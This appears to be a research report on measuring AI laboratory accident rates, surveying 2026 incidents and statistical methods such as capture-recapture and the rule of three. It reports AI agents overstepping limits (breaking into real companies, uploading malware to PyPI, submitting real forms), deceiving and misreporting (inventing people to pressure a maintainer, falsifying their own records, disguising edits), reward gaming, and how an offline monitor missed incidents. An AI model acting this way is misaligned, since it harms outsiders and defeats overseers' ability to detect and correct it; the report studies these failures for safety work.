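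In one case, the fictional company's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm of the three, and said in a later assessment that the model also deleted records. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

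The earliest of these cases dated from April. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three companies, and neither had noticed anything. A fourth case, which the first search had missed, came to light in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed it on 9 September. In that case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after trying and failing to abort its task, and the break-in went undiscovered for about seven months.

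The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI listed 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

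In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, though it wrote that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases. A joint review by AISI and Anthropic followed on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the review found the model had recognised that it might harm a real person and had carried on.

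### Unintended actions on live websites

Some tests need the real web, and a model can misbehave there without breaking out of a restricted environment. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

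The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes the incident as the first known case of an AI apparently trying to give the authorities a bogus tip.

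The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Search Engine Journal gives details of the others:

- Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation.
- An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
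- Haiku 4.5, with instructions to stop before the final step of a form, submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.
- Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that normally costs money, once from a local government's property map and once from a state agency's database.
- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had imposed as a protection against attacks.

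The state database case happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, so it is a rare public example of an accident in internal deployment. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these events minimal and regards them as much less serious than its earlier break-ins. It has kept most of the affected organisations anonymous at their request, so outsiders cannot check that judgment case by case.

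In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during training and testing. One of the sites publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

### Training faults

A training fault is an error that causes training to reward something the laboratory did not intend. It can occur without anything leaving the laboratory, and any harm comes later through the model's behaviour.

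*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known early example from OpenAI. In 2019, researchers there were training GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by present standards, to write text that people would rate highly. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the training rewarded text that people would rate poorly. Such an error would normally produce gibberish, but this bug also kept the text fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

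A less obvious fault concerns a model's written reasoning, the notes in which it works through a problem. In August Anthropic reported that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to use these notes. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. For example, if training penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its notes, the model might stop mentioning them but keep taking them. Staff who read the notes to catch misbehaviour would then wrongly think the model had improved.

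In April, partly to prevent such accidents, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for about a month. During that month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer and earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats.

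Models in training find unintended shortcuts all the time, so a count of every shortcut would mainly measure how closely staff looked. A narrower rule is to count a training fault when the laboratory's process departs from what the laboratory had decided. The reversed sign and Anthropic's accidental use of written reasoning both qualify. The "reviewer" episode does not, since the training process worked as Anthropic had built it, and staff noticed the bad result and reversed it.

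A training fault can also contribute to a later accident in another class. OpenAI found that training had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to its own incidents. Recording a training fault and a break-in it contributed to as two accidents would therefore count one chain of events twice.

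### Accidental publication

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model and, days later, the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Both exposures count as incidents because the company's systems made private material public, but they are not accidental releases as defined earlier, since no model, weights or model actions got out.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anybody download them. Meta had not decided to publish the weights, but the person who posted the link presumably acted on purpose, so the leak belongs with theft and misuse and should not count toward an accident rate. It is still useful for judging severity, because Meta had no way to recall copies of the weights, whereas PyPI removed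 Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour.

### When access is allowed but the act is not

AISI's case would not appear in a count of escapes from test environments. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that the agents did not break out. The institute had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do.

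The agents did not break a written rule either. AISI had not told them to stay off the open internet or to refrain from deceiving people, because it had not been clear that safety-trained models needed such instructions. Similarly, in the case of the Philadelphia tip, Haiku's instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Even in Anthropic's break-ins, the prompt stated as a fact that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. Anthropic has since asked its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions.

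An event should count as an incident if the staff would have refused permission had the model asked. This is a better test than whether a written rule was broken, which would exclude both AISI's case and the police tip and let a laboratory reduce its accident count by writing fewer rules. Nobody at AISI would have approved an attack on a stranger's software project, so that case counts as an incident. It is also an accidental release, because the agent's actions reached outsiders and AISI had not decided to allow them. But it should be left out of any rate for failures of isolation, because the isolation worked as AISI had set it up.

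OpenAI applied a stricter test when its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the company knew about the takeover but did not disclose it until Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI said that it was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour already on record. Under the definition used here, the takeover counts whether or not it caused harm. Its resemblance to earlier events is a reason to include it, because a rate measures how often such events happen.

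OpenAI changed its policy soon afterwards. On 16 September it published six further cases and a framework for reporting more. An event no longer has to cause harm or show a wider pattern to qualify, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. One of the six was an accidental release, in which a model put a file of research data on the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Another incident stayed inside the company. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes how a research model wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints.

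Mint's *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI misalignment as models bypass safeguards* reports that any employee can now submit a case for review. OpenAI's disclosures before and after 16 September therefore follow different definitions, so a rise between the two periods would not by itself mean its models had become more dangerous.

It can also be unclear whose record an event belongs to. AISI, a government institute, ran its test on its own systems, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in environments that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. An event can be assigned to either the model's developer or the outside organization, as long as the laboratory-years cover the same organization. If the count includes AISI's incident, the laboratory-years have to include AISI's own years of testing.

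### Human error or model behaviour

Anthropic changed its explanation of its break-ins within six weeks. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model (the harness is the software that connects a model to its test). The prompt had told the models that they were offline, and in their written reasoning they often described the real internet as a simulation. By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had read the evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

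The three models made different mistakes. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but when it saw signs of the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not that was true. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It was the only one of the three to stop once it realised its mistake.

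Anthropic still maintains that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. This is compatible with the September assessment, because each break-in required both an open connection and a model willing to attack what it found. For accidents of this kind,

incidents per run = share of runs with an open connection × chance that the model attacks a real system when the connection is open.

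Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 1,000 has an open connection by mistake and that the model attacks a real system in one in 20 of those runs. That gives one incident per 20,000 runs, and halving either rate halves the incident rate. In AISI's tests the connection was open by design, so whether a run led to an incident depended only on the model's behaviour and the difficulty of the task. Human error also played a part, because some prompts led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the exercise, though in other runs an agent behaved the same way with all the instructions it needed.

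A record limited to model failures would have excluded Anthropic's cases in July and included them in September, although nothing about the events had changed. Counting events whatever their cause, and recording the cause separately, is safer. The cause matters later, for judging whether a particular repair would have prevented the event.

### One incident or four

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs of the same test, and Anthropic counted this as one incident. AISI likewise wrote that its 19 actions were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents took part in what everyone treats as one event. The table gives the totals under three ways of counting. The last column counts events with a shared origin as one, so it merges Anthropic's four cases, which share a testing partner.

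| Case | Runs or agents that attacked outsiders | Incidents, as the organisation counts them | Incidents, if a shared origin counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 700 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic's break-ins | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| AISI's exercise | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | More than 700 | 6 | 3 |

The right count depends on the unit of exposure. For a rate per test run, the numerator should be the number of runs that went wrong, so Opus 4.7 contributes four. For a rate per laboratory-year, if runs were counted, those from one bad week at OpenAI could outnumber all other events in the record. The organisations' own count of six is better for that rate, as long as the estimate is also given for a count of three, because events that share an origin are not independent.

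Runs are not always independent. OpenAI's agents read one another's messages and divided up the work, so 700 agents joining an attack cannot be counted as 700 separate decisions. In AISI's exercise, later agents found and used accounts left behind by an earlier one. Runs also vary in length. Anthropic's seven runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, which left far more opportunity for something to go wrong than a test that ends in minutes.

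### METR's catalogue of agent incidents

Counting every event equally gives a break-in at Hugging Face the same weight as a form that a model submitted by mistake. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* addresses this by scoring each event on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done.

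Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A language model then ranks the incidents within each tier, overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

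The June 2026 version of the catalogue, which predates the July cases, lists 44 incidents. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

The July cases would score differently on the two scales. Anthropic's models broke into real companies but, by the company's account, never tried to conceal it, so they would score high on overreach and low on deception. AISI's worst run would score on both, since the agent invented people and, when someone publicly challenged its code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Hugging Face attack went further on deception than anything in the June catalogue. Agents there researched ways to falsify records of their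 own actions, and METR and Redwood found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The Philadelphia tip would probably score low on both scales. The tip was false, but Anthropic concluded from the transcript that Claude was producing example text and was not trying to deceive anyone.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates loss of control on a single scale of five warning levels, starting at 0 for normal operation, and places recent incidents at Level 2. A single number is simpler to report, but it cannot distinguish an agent that breaks in openly from one that does something minor and hides it, and the two call for different safeguards.

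METR's definition is narrower than the one used here. It covers only agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it excludes training faults, leaked files and Haiku's misjudged form submissions. It also makes inclusion depend on what the model knew, a point on which Anthropic changed its mind.

The catalogue's sources also make it unsuitable as a count. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Two came from companies that wished to remain anonymous. The other 24 came from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes more than how its models behave, and METR warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they did not report or did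 not catch.

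## Turning incident counts into a rate

Anthropic's two reviews of its own records are the best public data for estimating an AI accident rate, because they give both the number of incidents and the number of records searched. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in about 47,000 runs. After a fourth case came to light, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in about 120 million.

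The second rate is about 2,600 times lower than the first, although it is based on one more incident. Chance cannot explain a gap that large, since the 95% interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the first rate between 1 in 230,000 and 1 in 16,000. Nearly all of the difference comes from the denominator.

### Choosing the denominator

The 481 million transcripts include practice tasks from training, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a model starts for part of a job. In most of them, the model probably had no reason to attack anyone and no way to reach a target. Including such records lowers the rate without making anything safer, just as counting the hours a car is parked lowers its crash rate. Anthropic was right to search widely for incidents, but the number of transcripts it searched is a poor denominator for their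 rate.

Even the 141,006 runs may be too broad a denominator, because they are the runs in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, and the company has not published how many had an open connection. In AISI's exercise, where all 122 runs had an open connection, agents acted against outsiders in ten, or about one in 12. In Anthropic's runs, agents attacked outsiders in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Differences in models and tasks explain part of this gap, since Mythos 5 took most of the harmful actions at AISI. But if only a small share of Anthropic's runs had an open connection, the risk in those runs was far higher than one in 23,500.

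| Count | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 runs at AISI | 122 runs, all with internet access | 1 in 12 |
| 6 runs at Anthropic | 141,006 runs, access thought possible | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents at Anthropic | 141,006 runs, access thought possible | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 incidents at Anthropic | 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter flagged | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 incidents at Anthropic | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |

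Hours of agent work measure exposure better than runs in one way, because a long run offers more chances for something to go wrong. All seven of the runs behind Anthropic's four incidents lasted at least about 10 hours. If, for illustration, only one in 100 of the 141,006 runs lasted that long, the six bad runs in the July review would come from about 1,400 long ones, a rate of one in 235, and the short runs would only have enlarged the denominator. But a faster model does more in an hour, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the January break-in ended only when the model had used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process. Counting tokens or actions might therefore measure exposure better than counting hours.

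The training run is a suitable unit for counting training faults, because a reversed reward or a similar mistake can affect everything the model learns afterwards. Runs are too few and too large to be a good unit for counting break-ins. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Three runs are far too few to measure how often a fault occurs if it affects one run in 50.

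### From test runs to laboratory-years

Converting the rates in the table to rates per laboratory-year requires the number of runs a laboratory carries out in a year, but Anthropic has not said what period its 141,006 runs cover. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that it had not fully answered a question about the period, the models and the types of test (Casar 2026).

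We can still estimate a rough rate by assuming what period the searches cover. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking abilities in February 2025. If its searches cover everything from then until late July 2026, they span about 1.5 laboratory-years, and four incidents make 2.7 per laboratory-year. If they cover only January to July 2026, the rate is about 6.9. Counting the four incidents as one event, because one testing partner built all the environments, reduces these figures to 0.7 and 1.7. The estimates therefore range from about 0.7 to 7 events per laboratory-year, before allowing for chance or undetected incidents.

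These figures describe break-ins during one kind of test at one company, and none came near the usual thresholds for a catastrophe. The rate also cannot represent the whole industry. Anthropic's record attracts attention because the company searched and found something, but an industry rate must also include organisations that searched and found nothing. METR (2026), for example, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations. Laboratories that never searched should be excluded from both the count and the exposure, because their lack of reported incidents is not evidence that none occurred.

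### Runs that share a fault

The interval for three incidents treats them as independent, but all four of Anthropic's cases arose in Irregular's misconfigured environments. Running a test 1,000 times in a misconfigured environment counts as only one check on whether a laboratory configures its environments correctly, though it reveals a lot about how the model behaves after the mistake.

If the three incidents in the July review count as one event, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000 runs. The top of the interval is about 220 times the bottom, compared with 14 times when the three count separately. Anthropic has not published the number of separately built environments, which matters more for this purpose than the number of runs reviewed (141,006).

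An average over all the runs may also describe none of them well. If Irregular built the environments for a tenth of the runs, about 14,100, the rate in those runs would be one incident in 4,700, and the other 126,900 runs would have had none. A laboratory that used the average of one in 47,000 to plan its next tests would expect too few incidents in Irregular's environments and probably too many elsewhere. Neither rate would apply after the laboratory repaired the misconfiguration.

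The dependence can extend beyond a single company. The Next Web had reported over the summer on breaches involving three laboratories and one vendor.

### A laboratory-year that grows

An AI laboratory can run more AI agents to multiply its work without hiring anyone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

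Incidents per laboratory-year are the product of two quantities:

incidents per laboratory-year = incidents per hour of agent work × hours of agent work per laboratory-year.

Suppose a laboratory has one incident a year and its agent work grows by a factor of 4.6. At the same risk per hour, it should expect 4.6 incidents the following year. If it halves the risk per hour, it should still expect 2.3. A rate per laboratory-year alone would show more accidents and hide the improvement in safeguards. A rate per hour alone can also mislead, because a fall in it can reassure a company whose yearly total is rising. Both rates are necessary because outsiders bear the harm from all the year's incidents.

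Epoch AI's figure is only a proxy for a laboratory's own exposure because it covers chips around the world, including those that serve customers. Epoch AI also expects the growth to slow. Evidence from inside a laboratory also suggests growth but is less precise. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews, and they measure productivity rather than hours of agent work.

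Better data exist, but outsiders may not get them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Laboratories are likely to treat the amount of internal agent work as sensitive for the same reason. Outsiders could then see some of the incidents but have to guess the amount of work.

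The risk per run also changes from model to model. Anthropic gave eight models a simulated hacking test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. These figures are probably too high in absolute terms, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but the differences between models still matter when pooling runs. A laboratory that replaced Mythos 5 with Sonnet 5 could run nearly seven times as many such tests and expect about the same number of harmful runs.

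### Incidents that nobody found

The first search, done by an AI agent, missed one of the four incidents, the January break-in, because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling material for METR, and then ran the search of 481 million transcripts. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

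Ecologists have a method, called capture and recapture, for estimating how many cases two searches have both missed. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and see how many of the fish carry marks. If M fish were marked, the second catch contains C fish, and R of those have marks, then the marked share of the catch, R/C, should be close to the marked share of the lake, M/N. Solving for the total gives

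N = M × C / R.

Anthropic's July search "marked" three incidents (M = 3). The wide search caught four (C = 4), including the same three (R = 3), so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4. A common correction for small samples, (M + 1)(C + 1)/(R + 1) − 1, also gives 4. Taken at face value, the method implies that Anthropic has found every incident.

That conclusion assumes that the searches were independent and that every incident was about equally easy to find. Neither assumption holds here. Anthropic already knew about all four cases when it ran the wide search, so staff could check whether the search was finding them and adjust it if it was not. Both searches also used AI to help review the same kind of records, so both could miss an incident that left few traces in a transcript.

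A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there were 14 incidents, four conspicuous and ten obscure, and each search has a 90% chance of finding each conspicuous incident and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each search finds 4.6 incidents, and 3.3 of them appear in both. The formula then gives about 6.3 incidents, fewer than half the true number. The searches overlap heavily because both tend to find the conspicuous incidents, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

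Tests of Anthropic's monitoring give a reason to expect such blind spots. The company ran an offline monitor, which checks transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, too few to catch the case, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. When staff removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. It did catch the case in which the research model broke into a company's application, but probably only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm. Incidents can therefore be harder to find when a model misjudges its situation, and the worst errors of judgment may be underrepresented in the count. OpenAI's agents went further and falsified some of their own records.

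A better second search would use a different kind of evidence, such as network logs, which record connections regardless of what the model believed or wrote. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had kept these logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. Reports from victims would also be independent, but they seem to be rare. The two companies Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed nothing. PyPI's security system automatically removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own review. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory has had no accidents.

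The count also covers only serious incidents. The wide search found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins, but less serious ones kept appearing. Anthropic discovered one of these, the false police tip, about three weeks after it published the result. One in 120 million can therefore only be a rate for serious break-ins, and the rate for all incidents must be higher.

### How long detection takes

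The known cases took between three days and about seven months to come to light.

| Case | First harmful action | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's exercise | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three break-ins | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
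| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months |

OpenAI's delay of eight days would be nearly eight weeks if measured from 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet. Security staff or monitoring software detected unusual activity in the two incidents with short delays, while reviews of old transcripts uncovered the two with the longest delays. Anthropic acknowledges that until July it monitored some high-risk tests but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A laboratory that reviews a random tenth of its transcripts will find about a tenth of its incidents, even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

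Delays in discovering incidents make recent periods look safer than they were. Suppose every incident is eventually discovered, and the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of three months, so that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of being found each day. A laboratory that counts incidents from the past 12 months will have found about 75% of them, so it should multiply its count by 1.3. If it counts only the past three months, it will have found about 37% and should multiply by 2.7. Because AI changes so quickly, the most recent months are the most relevant to next year's risk, but their counts are the least complete. The true average delay is probably longer than the table suggests, since the table can include only incidents that someone has found.

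Better monitoring also distorts the count, because it finds incidents that would previously have been missed. Anthropic has since added its escape classifier and extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of agents, so part of any rise in known incidents in 2027 will come from better detection.

A laboratory may know about an incident and not disclose it. OpenAI knew about the takeover of the German wiki but had not disclosed it when outside researchers, the Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts there by its agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Next Web reports that researchers later said the company's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. The published rate is therefore the true rate times the chance that a laboratory finds an incident, times the chance that it then discloses it. If each chance is one half, the true rate is four times the published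 one.

### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reports could reduce the second of these losses. California's SB 53 requires reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts them from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

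The first summary may contain little about the accidents of 2026 because the law sets a high bar for what companies must report, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and no published account of the 2026 break-ins describes any of these. One category that requires no physical harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test of hacking skill, so their case might qualify, but a company could argue either side.

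The recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would extend the law's reporting requirement to cases of lost control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). They would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not law, and legislators cannot propose bills until they return on 7 December. If the wider definition passes, incident counts from before and after the change will not be comparable, as with OpenAI's own disclosures.

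The shorter deadline would help victims more than it would improve the statistics. The 15 days start at discovery, so a 48-hour rule would speed up reports by at most 13 days, while the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them, faster than the current law would require even if it covered them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Trump administration officials said on 9 October that AI companies must notify affected parties, but this too depends on companies discovering the incidents.

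In Europe, the AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. The deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property, and here too they run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it injures no one, so the code may cover break-ins that California's law leaves out. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

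*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. For estimating a rate, the main gap in that evidence is exposure, meaning how many runs or hours of agent work a laboratory carried out. The state's reporting form must include the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the law does not require the form to include exposure. A laboratory with two incidents in ten thousand runs and another with two in ten million would each add two to the state's total.

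## What can be inferred when no catastrophe has happened

No published account describes an accident at an AI laboratory that reached California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Dividing zero accidents by the number of laboratory-years gives a poor estimate of the rate, because the result is zero whether a laboratory has worked safely for a day or a century. A record without accidents can still rule out high rates, and it rules out more of them as laboratory-years accumulate.

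### The upper bound from zero events

If the rate is λ, the chance of no catastrophe in n laboratory-years is exp(−λn). By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies exp(−λn) = 0.05, so

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n laboratory-years without an accident, the 95% upper bound on the risk per laboratory-year is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 300 operations without one, the risk per operation could still be as high as 1%. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same rule to dispute Fouchier's claim about viral infections.

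Suppose ten AI laboratories work for five years without a catastrophe. Those fifty laboratory-years give a bound of 3/50, or 6% per laboratory-year. Much lower rates would still be alarming, and the record is only weak evidence against them. At a rate of 1.4% per laboratory-year, for example, the chance of no catastrophe in fifty laboratory-years is about one half. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of work by the same ten laboratories.

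The bound also holds only if the laboratory-years are independent. If one fault could affect all ten laboratories at once, the record contains only five years of evidence about that fault, and the bound on its rate is 60% a year.

Test runs accumulate much faster than laboratory-years, so a laboratory can get a tighter bound per run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets an upper bound on the combined probability of all types of failure that testing has not yet revealed. Unlike the rule of three, which assumes that testers fix the number of tests in advance, this bound stays valid whenever they decide to stop. The trial of the method drew 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961, repeating the draw 1,000 times. It compared the bound with the true probability of an unseen failure, which could be calculated because the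 whole collection was known.

Such a bound applies only to situations like those tested. A bound calculated from properly isolated runs would not have covered Anthropic's break-ins, which depended on an open connection.

### A bound is not an estimate

Physicists confused the two in a dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. Busza and colleagues argued from the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years. Dar and colleagues argued from the observed rate of supernovae and put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million.

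In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) objected that these figures were only upper bounds. Dar and colleagues had written that running the collider for 500 million years would be safe, but their bound of 2 in 100 million per ten years allowed a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time. There are 50 million ten-year periods in 500 million years, so the expected number of catastrophes at that bound is one.

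Kent proposed judging an upper bound on risk by asking whether people would go ahead with the experiment if they knew the risk was that high. With 6 billion people alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from Busza and colleagues, 1 in 100,000, amounts to 60,000. Kent thought no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The true risk might still be zero, as current theory implies, and a weak bound can add to a case for safety that has other support. Busza and colleagues withdrew their claim that the bounds alone were reassuring.

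In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the mistake might have arisen. If a catastrophe at the collider were almost certain, cosmic rays should have created at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be about exp(−10,000), which makes its survival look like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving rises to exp(−1), or 37%. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against a high risk but almost no evidence against a small one.

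The 6% upper bound for AI laboratories fails Kent's test. At that rate, ten laboratories would have a 45% chance of at least one catastrophe every year, which nobody would accept. Fifty laboratory-years without a catastrophe are therefore not enough by themselves to show that the work is safe, though they are not evidence that the rate is near 6%.

Another problem with using the bound as an estimate is that the pessimism compounds when several such figures are combined, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose three independent safeguards have each passed 100 tests without a failure, so each failure rate has an upper bound of 3%. If all three really failed 3% of the time, the chance of three clean records would be only about 1 in 8,000. Multiplying the three bounds is therefore far more pessimistic than the 5% standard used for each one.

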